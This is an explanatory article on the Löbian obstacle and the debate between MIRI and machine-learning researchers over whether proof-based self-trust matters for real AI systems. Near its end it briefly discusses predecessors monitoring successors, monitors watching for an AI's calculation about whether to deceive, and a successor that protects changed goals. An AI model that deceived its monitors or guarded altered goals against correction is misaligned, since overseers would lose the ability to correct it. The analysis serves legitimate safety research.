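# Machine-learning researchers' skepticism that the Löbian obstacle matters for real AI systems

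## What is the Löbian obstacle, and why did MIRI think it mattered for AI?

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic about machines that build or modify other machines. Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to create a successor (a new or modified AI system) that follows the same rule. In the most straightforward design, the first system cannot approve the successor, even though both accept the same proofs. Approval would require the first system to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it cannot.

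The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, held workshops on the problem in 2012 and 2013 and made it part of its research on self-improving systems. Several researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems acquire their behaviour from data or feedback, replied that the problem has little bearing on the systems people build. Both sides accept Löb's theorem, but they disagree about whether a difficulty for machines that reason by formal proof matters for machines that mostly do not.

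### An agent that acts only on proofs

The first agent, A, reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough to include basic arithmetic. A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A is considering building a successor, B, that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Building B is itself an action, so A needs a proof in T that building B is safe, which amounts to a proof that everything B does will be safe.

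A can get part of the way by reading B's program. The program shows that B performs an action b only after finding a proof in T of "b is safe". A wants to conclude that b really is safe. To get there, T has to prove, for every action b:

*If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.*

A human designer takes this step readily, since nobody would build an agent on T without believing T's theorems. Löb's theorem limits when T can prove the step valid for its own proofs. If a theory that includes basic arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some sentence φ, then it already proves φ. In symbols, if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ, where □φ means "T proves φ".

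When φ is "b is safe", T can prove the conditional for an action b only if it also proves that b is safe. A needs the conditional for every b, so T would have to prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, and an agent using such a theory would approve anything. If T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, it cannot prove the conditional for any action that it does not already prove safe. A therefore lacks the general premise it needs and cannot approve B this way.

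Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a false sentence such as "0 = 1". The conditional is then "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the statement that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

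Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analyzed the problem for a more detailed design. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but not fully trusted component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the proof fails, the agent takes the default action. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. If the theory used for the proofs contains an axiom of trust in itself, Löb's theorem yields the absurd result that the default is the worst policy available, so every suggestion passes. With ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and no such axiom, the agent cannot justify even an obviously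 harmless rewrite.

The axiom of trust leads to a second failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a good argument for waiting longer, so the button will get pressed either way. It therefore waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button is never pressed. An agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button at once, because it cannot prove that its future self will. A fix for the Löbian obstacle therefore has to give the agent more trust in its successors, but not so much that it procrastinates forever.

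Real machines cannot search through proofs of unlimited length, but this limit does not by itself make Löb's theorem harmless. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

### The tower of theories

A theory can prove the soundness of a weaker theory, which suggests a workaround. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem as, roughly, that mathematical systems can only "trust" systems weaker than themselves. The post introduced an attempt to get around the obstacle using probabilities.

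In a tower of theories, T0 is ZFC, and T1 is T0 with added axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2. No theory in the tower proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem causes no problem. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, because T3 proves that T2 is sound. In the same way, the agent using T2 can approve a successor that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0. After these three hand-offs, no lower theory remains in the tower, and the agent using T0 cannot approve a successor that relies on T0.

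Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number. Fallenstein and Soares began at T7, got seven rewrites, and remarked that the result "does not seem particularly satisfactory". The designers have to fix the number of generations at the outset, for a process that MIRI expected to run to billions of steps. Each successor also accepts less mathematics than its builder, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

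MIRI wanted agents that could keep creating successors indefinitely without losing strength. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called a design "tiling" if its agents approve successors of the same design, with similar goals, generation after generation, like tiles repeating across a floor. The paper presents the obstacle as the problem that arises from formalising this idea in the most direct way.

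Less direct approaches work better. Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one trustworthy, so an agent moving along the sequence never reaches a last theory. This trust covers only statements that some mechanically checkable condition holds at every time step. For example, "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", asserted for every t, has this form if the environment is computable. The obstacle therefore defeats the obvious design, but logicians had found partial ways around it by 2014. MIRI never based its case for studying the obstacle on the claim that proof-based self-improvement was impossible.

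### What MIRI claimed, and what it did not

The motivation came from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein explained that once an AI is as good as people at AI research, it can improve itself, and the improved version can do the same, until the result far surpasses any human. If that happens, the final system's goals depend on how well each earlier system judged its successor.

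Such judgments cannot rest on predicting the successor's every move, because an agent that could do that would already be as smart as its successor. MIRI used the name Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for reasoning reliably about a more capable agent whose actions one cannot predict in detail. People face a mild form of the same limit. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, did not know which moves it would make. But they understood how it searched through possible games, so they were justified in believing that it was trying to win.

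*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out where the Löbian obstacle fit in MIRI's plans. Agent foundations is MIRI's theoretical research programme on reasoning, decision and self-reference in idealised agents. One part of it, highly reliable agent design, is the search for a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. Vingean reflection was one of four topics in that part, and the Löbian obstacle was an open problem within Vingean reflection.

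MIRI's researchers repeatedly rejected the forecast that advanced AI would be a theorem prover. In the 2013 interview, Fallenstein called the proof-based agent a "toy model" and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares wrote that their own formal setting "is not a realistic assumption". Their later report *Vingean Reflection*, whose abstract appeared in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) also named a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" as probably the fastest route to general AI.

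MIRI argued that a gap in the idealised theory signals a gap in understanding. If nobody can explain how an agent with perfect logic and unlimited computing time could justifiably trust a successor that reasons as it does, nobody knows what a practical system is approximating when it seems to do so. Soares and Fallenstein supported this argument with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers used the concepts of trees and backtracking to design and judge practical chess programs.

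The analogy is partly sound. Chess programs of the kind Shannon had in mind were simplified versions of the ideal search, so understanding the ideal helped with the practice. It is much less clear whether a system trained on data is similarly related to an agent that acts on proofs, and a skeptic can accept the account of chess while denying that it applies to trained systems.

Fallenstein also made a more testable prediction, that a self-improving AI would probably use something very like formal proof to check its own rewrites. For an AI to have a 99% chance of keeping its goals through a billion rewrites, the risk at each step can be no more than about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot give that much confidence, because the AI will become far more powerful than anything available to test it on. Machine-checked proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that might. Luke Muehlhauser, the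 interviewer and then MIRI's executive director, objected that formal verification scales badly and takes a great deal of human labour. Fallenstein expected future AIs to be capable of it.

Unlike the claim about understanding, this prediction assumes that self-improvement will consist of a very long series of separate rewrites, that the system itself will vet each one, and that catching and repairing errors afterwards will be impractical. MIRI's researchers had a second argument that did not depend on proofs. They argued that similar problems of self-reference would arise in probabilistic reasoners, and they could cite some early results on probabilistic self-trust as support.

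### Steinhardt's objection in 2013

Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student working on machine learning and program verification, thought the whole line of argument too abstract. He was commenting on Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), which argued that useful theoretical results often arrive decades after the tools for them exist, and cited MIRI-related work on probabilistic logic as an example. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove facts about software even though the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can settle it for all programs.

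Fallenstein replied that the comparison missed the point, because MIRI was not trying to get around undecidability and everyone in the field already knew that a problem undecidable in general can have many useful special cases that are decidable.

Steinhardt then proposed letting a program replace the routine that chooses its actions only if the new routine provably does better from some point on. Checking this may be hopeless for arbitrary routines, but the AI can choose routines that are easy to check. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and list every transition that might occur between them, which leaves a finite system that a computer can analyse completely. More generally, Steinhardt suggested requiring a proof that each modification is safe.

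Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started from exactly that last rule. Steinhardt was willing to trust the first AI because it accepts only modifications with a safety proof, and because what has been proved safe is safe. The AI needs the same reasoning to trust a successor that follows the same rule, but Löb's theorem prevents this. Detailed checking would not solve the problem over a long chain of successors, because the people who build the first AI cannot inspect the millionth, which its predecessor will have designed on principles they do not understand. They can only argue that it must be safe because of how it was produced, and the first AI, which is not much smarter than they are, will have to argue in the same way.

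Fallenstein was right about the logic. Requiring a proof for each modification leads to the obstacle as soon as the successor has to keep the requirement and act on proofs nobody has yet seen. Steinhardt's finite scheme avoids the obstacle, but it limits successors to behaviour that their builder can analyse in detail. That limit may be acceptable for many systems. The proof requirement still has defenders in programming-language research. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs should attach proofs to their modifications, so that one can establish properties of the whole system despite the changes.

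However, the reply did not resolve Steinhardt's main complaint, which was that MIRI had shown no concrete case in which the obstacle would trouble a realistic system. His own experience with AI and verification suggested that it would not. Fallenstein could offer only toy models that ran into the obstacle, and said this was because nobody could yet write down a realistic general AI of any kind. Paul Christiano, who had devised the probabilistic result, agreed with Steinhardt that Muehlhauser had overstated its significance. But Christiano also thought existing theory was missing something, since no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality".

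Toward the end, Fallenstein tried to pin down the disagreement by asking whether Steinhardt expected there to be some form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, that avoids Löb's theorem and is still reliable enough for an AI to modify itself safely. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI research would find a safe form of it without looking for one.

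## What did the 2016 reviewers and Daniel Dewey conclude, and how did MIRI answer?

Three years after his exchange with Fallenstein, Steinhardt became one of four technical advisers who assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was deciding how much to give the institute. The others were Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered among its best. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, partly to show what further hires might contribute and partly to avoid work that Christiano had helped produce.

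Two advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth item, logical induction, was an unpublished method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

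All five items belonged to highly reliable agent design. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Only "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned a system's trust in reasoning like its own. The review's direct evidence on the Löbian obstacle is therefore three reviews of that paper.

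Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund, though it called this second judgment particularly tentative. The advisers agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

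Open Philanthropy still saw reasons to fund some of MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and people clearly qualified to judge its research were hard to find. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

### What Fallenstein and Kumar built

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a limited form of self-trust in working software. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the basis of a family of proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs. The paper distinguishes outer HOL, the logic the software runs, from inner HOL, a mathematical description of the same logic written inside outer HOL.

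Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models, the interpretations that satisfy its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar added software that builds one particular model in which inner statements mean the same as their outer counterparts. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model and therefore also true outside it. This gives outer HOL the step "if φ is provable, then φ".

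Gödel's theorem implies that this step needs an extra assumption. Outer HOL has to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations of set theory. Inner HOL cannot make the same assumption, so outer HOL is stronger than the system it trusts, just as T1 is stronger than T0 in the tower of theories.

The paper's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update has to leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, the designers need the trust step only once. A more flexible system would accept any update that comes with a proof of safety, including updates that alter the replacement mechanism, so its designers need a trust step they can repeat.

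Fallenstein and Kumar obtain one with model polymorphism, a technique Fallenstein and Soares had proposed earlier. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that t inaccessible cardinals exist. The system accepts version v only with a proof that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v).

If C(t + 1) is true, then inner HOL has a model in which C(t) is true, so the proof that came with v establishes that v is safe for t further updates. The update that installed v adds one more, so the original system is safe for t + 1 updates, provided its designers have verified the rest of it. Version v can impose the same rule on its own successor, because each step removes one cardinal from the assumption and leaves one fewer update to cover.

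Because t is a variable, designers don't have to fix the number of generations in advance, as they would with a finite tower. But whoever verifies the first version must assume C(t) for every t. Set theorists can justify this with a stronger but fairly common assumption, that a Mahlo cardinal exists.

The project also tested how hard the engineering would be. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that purely mathematical work would give researchers a poor sense of where the practical difficulties lay, and the implementation did run into problems that were not apparent from the theory. Fallenstein and Kumar left building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

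### The reviews and Soares's answers

The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was impressed, calling the paper the first demonstration, in a general-purpose proof assistant, of a tower of self-reasoning that could be made as deep as one liked. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, but that one of them could probably finish the implementation in well under a year. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had tried the method on a self-updating program. Such a program would need a working proof checker inside HOL, which Fallenstein and Kumar had not built.

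Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, agreed with this assessment in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He reported that the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed development. He said the aim was to push program verification researchers toward tools that could handle systems that adapt and reason about themselves. He had also underestimated the paper's reception, giving only a 10% chance that outside reviewers would rate it "good".

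The outside reviewer judged the paper's logic and engineering. Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers considered its value for AI safety, and both doubted that practical systems would encounter the obstacle. One endorsed an essay by Christiano on self-improvement and thought that probabilistic reasoners could probably judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs. This adviser also expected developers to train systems to reason well without a principled account of how the systems do it, so experiments would have to establish whether they were reliable.

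Yet the same adviser thought reasonable people could disagree, and suspected that those who considered the matter settled had not examined MIRI's side carefully. Proof has been a powerful tool, and there is a real gap in knowledge about how to apply it to self-modifying systems. Developers might someday prove strong properties of an AI that still had wide freedom of action, which would make work like this very relevant. The adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research. Its assumptions were somewhat less plausible than those behind some other proposals, but its relevance was clearer if they held.

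Soares accepted most of this. He agreed that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the analogous problems, since humans more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into a formal theory. He objected to the adviser's suggestion that MIRI expected robust reasoners to be "meaningfully analogous" to logical ones. The systems MIRI had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, and its researchers used logic because it offered ready-made tools for stating claims about what a program will do.

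This was a large concession to the skeptics, because if a good probabilistic reasoner would probably escape the obstacle, then the obstacle is weak evidence that future AI will fail to trust its successors. The remaining claim is that nobody yet understands why such trust is justified in the cases where it is.

The other adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research. They expected AI systems to reason heuristically, using logic where it helps but not fundamentally working by proving theorems. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates something that would not work, the approximation probably will not work well either. The self-referential constructions behind results like Gödel's also arise outside logic-based systems, so anyone designing heuristics that reason about themselves needs to know what separates reliable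 self-reference from the kind that fails. He acknowledged plenty of good reasons to think the problem might not need solving yet, but did not think reliance on heuristics was one of them.

Soares's reply works only if the heuristics approximate the defective ideal. A trained system may instead have learned whatever habits of self-assessment succeeded in training, without being derived from a proof-based agent. Human self-trust, which Soares cited, developed without the missing theory and works tolerably well. His argument gives designers a reason to want the theory, but it does not show that heuristic systems will fail without it.

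The adviser also thought that even an AI based on theorem proving would have easier ways around the Löbian obstacle. It could have a modular structure and improve one component at a time, as long as each component kept certain fairly weak properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, but he gave too little detail to judge how general the failure was.

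The adviser's other suggestion was to add enough axioms of trust to support any chosen finite number of successors. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but said MIRI was trying to understand why its best models of abstract reasoning break down when they reason about themselves. It did not have an arithmetical agent that was ready to run except for a large enough number. MIRI regarded the Löbian obstacle as a symptom of the deeper problem, which adding axioms would leave unsolved. The adviser had anticipated this answer and found it reasonable, but thought the scenario too improbable to be exciting as safety research. The adviser added that if AI did turn out to be based on theorem proving, it was probably much further off, which made the problem less urgent.

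### Two disagreements about strategy

Soares thought that he and the advisers agreed about the likely course of AI. Like them, he expected that, by default, the builders of the first smarter-than-human systems would lack a principled understanding of how those systems reason. He thought they disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems with human interests without that understanding, and he was much more pessimistic than they were. He also thought it easier than they did to change, through basic research, which kind of transformative AI comes first.

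An adviser who reviewed another submission, *Inductive Coherence*, wanted more research of a different kind, which finds a specific flaw in a method people use and fixes it. The adviser's example was double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular method for training systems through rewards, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, which could become systematic overconfidence in a reasoning system. Double Q-learning corrects this, and researchers found that it also improved the performance of modern systems. Soares agreed that such research was worth doing, but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI. He wanted to know whether dedicated research could cause a shift as large as the one from expert systems, with their hand-written rules, to deep learning.

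MIRI's case needs a favourable answer to both of these questions, and Löb's theorem settles neither. If alignment is manageable without MIRI's theory, the effort is largely unnecessary. Even if alignment does require principled understanding, the theory will describe systems that nobody builds unless basic research can redirect the field.

In an email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the benefit would come from stating problems crisply and from the simple properties of their solutions, since "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

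### Dewey's estimates

Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a fuller assessment in 2017. It covered all of highly reliable agent design (HRAD): Vingean reflection, logical uncertainty, decision theory and epistemology (the study of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it). None of Dewey's figures applies to the Löbian obstacle alone.

Dewey reconstructed MIRI's case roughly as follows. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, its designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he doubted whether HRAD would supply an account that applied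 to real systems.

Dewey tentatively gave HRAD a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. HRAD aims for a complete set of principles for some aspect of reasoning, and Dewey could find no case of anyone using such a set to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than that. The principles might also require too much computation, or lose their desirable properties once engineers approximated them. Even if one could describe a neural network as approximating some ideal reasoner, the description might not help anyone understand how the network fails.

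HRAD also had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. Dewey considered whether MIRI's distance from academia explained this. Dewey did blame social barriers for the shortage of professional philosophers advocating MIRI's decision theory, because the few known to have examined it seriously thought well of it. But HRAD lacked comparable support from AI researchers who had looked at it closely. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and with nuance, which made prejudice or misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

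Given both doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment work. Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10% after accounting for other alignment work, and considered this figure the relevant one for funding decisions.

The drop came mainly from an approach Dewey called learning to reason from humans, influenced by Christiano's writing. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, and to check with people when it is on unfamiliar ground. The AI could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorse. Dewey was about 75% confident that other research, especially this approach, was more promising than HRAD. He thought it fitted current methods, and that if it did need deeper theory,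 failures in earlier systems would probably show this in time. Dewey named logical uncertainty as one part of HRAD that might still prove necessary, but did not mention Vingean reflection there.

Dewey thought a 10% chance of significant help was enough reason to continue some HRAD research, especially since few others would fund it. Dewey considered MIRI about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

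Soares responded that Dewey's summary was decent but made MIRI sound too concerned with perfection. He did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or proven safe before it was worth running. He worried about early design choices that look small but prove very hard to undo, such as the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. This position differs considerably from Fallenstein's 2013 prediction that a self-improving AI would need something like formal proof for each rewrite.

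He also thought AIXI was a poor test of what theory can do, because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He considered Shannon, Turing and Bayes better precedents, because their theories helped engineers choose tools and judge whether they were making progress. Bayesian reasoning had proved useful in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. The example is weaker support for HRAD's work on the Löbian obstacle, since it provides little evidence about whether that work would have comparable practical value.

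Part of the dispute came from different ideas of what HRAD was supposed to deliver. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish the hope for a theory precise enough to build an AI from the more modest hope of becoming less confused about reasoning and agency. They read Dewey as attacking the first hope. In support of the second, they quote Soares, who expected HRAD to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. Dewey's point about complete theories has less force against the modest hope, but that hope is also harder to test. Rice and Manheim report the objection that an imprecise theory would be too many steps removed from real systems to help align them.

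### The choice of advisers and the 2017 grant

A reader of Dewey's assessment complained that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches to alignment based on it. Open Philanthropy had not similarly sought out likely critics when it funded OpenAI, where two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, then worked. Another participant, who was also critical of deep learning, replied that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had first pursued MIRI's approach and later moved toward machine learning. The first reader then listed several people who had contributed to MIRI's research forum but were not on its staff at the time of the grant.

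The reply is a good defence of Christiano's place on the panel, but it does not cover the other three members. Machine-learning researchers were well placed to judge whether MIRI's theory would apply to systems like those they built, but they had less authority on whether advanced AI would resemble those systems or whether research could change how advanced AI develops. Soares thought the dispute depended on these last two questions.

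Open Philanthropy returned to the question sooner than it had planned, and in October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described the grant as by far the largest contribution the institute had received. At $1.25 million a year, it was close to the level that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

Open Philanthropy made a large grant to MIRI in 2017 mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the funder explained that it had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. It remained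 skeptical of the research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but now saw a much stronger case that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable. Logical induction is a theory of probabilistic reasoning, and the announcement did not revisit the advisers' doubts about proof-based self-trust.

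## Do learned or probabilistic reasoners escape the obstacle?

By 2016 Soares and at least one of the advisers agreed that a good probabilistic reasoner would probably not run into the Löbian obstacle. Christiano had already argued this in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the essay on the website Arbital that that adviser endorsed. He went further than Soares, expecting a human-level reasoner to handle self-improvement correctly without any special theory and preferring to work on other parts of AI safety.

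His argument starts from an agent, A, that shares our values, represented by a utility function U, and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as people do. A is considering an action that would create another agent, B, perhaps a new design or a later version of A. To evaluate the action, A needs to estimate the expected value of U if B exists. A will not misjudge this quantity in any predictable direction, because it estimates it as well as people would. If B also maximizes U, A will understand that B's existence tends to be good. A does not need a proof that everything B concludes is true.

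Christiano concluded that developers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, because judging successors is part of reasoning well. If they have not, he argued, they can leave it to the human-level AI.

Both conclusions depend heavily on Christiano's assumptions. "Any quantity" includes the value of a successor, so he assumes competence at the judgment in dispute. A system trained on data could estimate most things well and this one badly, since it would have had little feedback about agents more capable than itself. The assumption that A shares our values is even larger, because alignment research exists mainly to bring that about. Still, the argument narrows the question to whether self-trust is worth working on early, when a capable AI could do the same work later. MIRI would have to show that it is, and Christiano thought nobody had yet made a strong case.

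### Self-trust as evidence

The proof-based agent runs into the Löbian obstacle because it needs to accept, without exception, that whatever the theory proves is true. Christiano thought an agent should treat its own judgments more like those of a wise peer. A peer's opinion can be strong evidence, but new considerations can overturn it. To the extent that people trust themselves, they do so because they have observed how reliable they are, not because they have an axiom of self-trust.

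His example is the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose he learns that he assigns X a probability of 49%. Then X is true, so he changes his mind and believes it. He would likewise come to believe a sentence Y if he learned "I assign Y a probability of 49%, and Y is true". In both cases the new information makes the old estimate irrelevant, but with X that information is the fact that he held the estimate.

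In the example, once he believes X, he no longer assigns it a probability below 50%, so X seems to become false again. The revision settles only if X refers to his belief at a particular time. Logical induction handles such sentences by specifying that time.

Christiano also considered the worry that designers might leave a valid pattern of reasoning out of the first AI. That AI would regard the pattern as an error and build successors that reject it too, so the mistake could become permanent. He replied that an AI trying to predict accurately will provisionally accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to accurate predictions, and can learn the laws of arithmetic this way just as it learns laws of nature. Human reasoning came from natural selection, which is not a logical reasoner.

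Of the essay's points, this reply applies most directly to learned systems, which acquire their habits of reasoning through correction. It works best for claims that someone can check. The first correction may come too late for a prediction about whether a more capable successor will keep its goals in situations nobody has tested.

Christiano agreed that some questions remained open, such as how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy and how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence. He thought answering them would require quite different techniques from MIRI's.

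### How much confidence does each change need?

Fallenstein demanded very high confidence on the assumption that there would be a billion rewrites. Christiano called talk of billions misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or more than 13. By then the AI is so much better at designing AI that the original work is obsolete, so the original designers have to vouch for tens of changes at most. They also lose little by saving up small changes until together they make a 30% improvement, because while they wait they work at no less than 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the speed they could have had.

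The requirement becomes far easier to meet. An AI can accept a risk of about one in 3,000 at each of 30 changes and still have a 99% chance of getting through them all, if the risks are equal and independent. Fallenstein's figures allowed a risk of only one in 100 billion per change. Christiano also doubted that the risks were independent. An ordinary software update contains many small features, yet it is not overwhelmingly likely to fail, partly because related failures tend to happen together.

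He thought normal engineering could supply much of the remaining confidence. The worst bugs are hidden because they leave a program's behaviour almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimizes for. He expected these to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. Earlier versions of a system can monitor their successors, and an unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervisory systems fail at once. An AI deciding whether to deceive presumably has to calculate the advantages and disadvantages, and a monitor could look for that calculation. If a change brings only a small gain, the old version is nearly as capable as the new one, and can listen to its arguments and evaluate its finished work.

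None of this requires a solution to the Löbian obstacle. But these are empirical claims about how AI systems fail, and they could be wrong even if the systems handle probabilities well. Christiano assumed that AI design generally involves no adversary searching for the rare case in which a safeguard breaks. He considered whether an AI pursuing its own goals might be such an adversary, but did not think it closely resembled one. A successor that had acquired different goals and wanted to protect them would resemble one much more closely.

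The count of tens of changes also includes only those for which the original designers are responsible. The chain of successors continues after that, and if an early change alters the AI's goals, the more capable designer that results has no reason to change them back.

### A probability function that describes itself

Christiano's essay assumes that an agent can hold sensible beliefs about its own beliefs. He, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proved a version of this in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not.

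The four replaced truth with probability. Their function P assigns a probability to every sentence, and the language includes a symbol for P, so sentences can mention their own probabilities. P has to be coherent, which means that P(φ) is the share of all possible models in which φ is true, under some fixed weighting of the models. P also gives probability 1 to every theorem of a background theory such as ZFC. The reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

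*If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

If P assigns φ a probability of 0.3, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and the same holds for any closer bounds around 0.3. P cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) is exactly 0.3.

This small imprecision keeps the system consistent, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains. Let G be the sentence "P gives G a probability below 0.5". If P(G) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is what G states, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) is therefore exactly 0.5, and P leaves open whether P(G) is slightly below 0.5.

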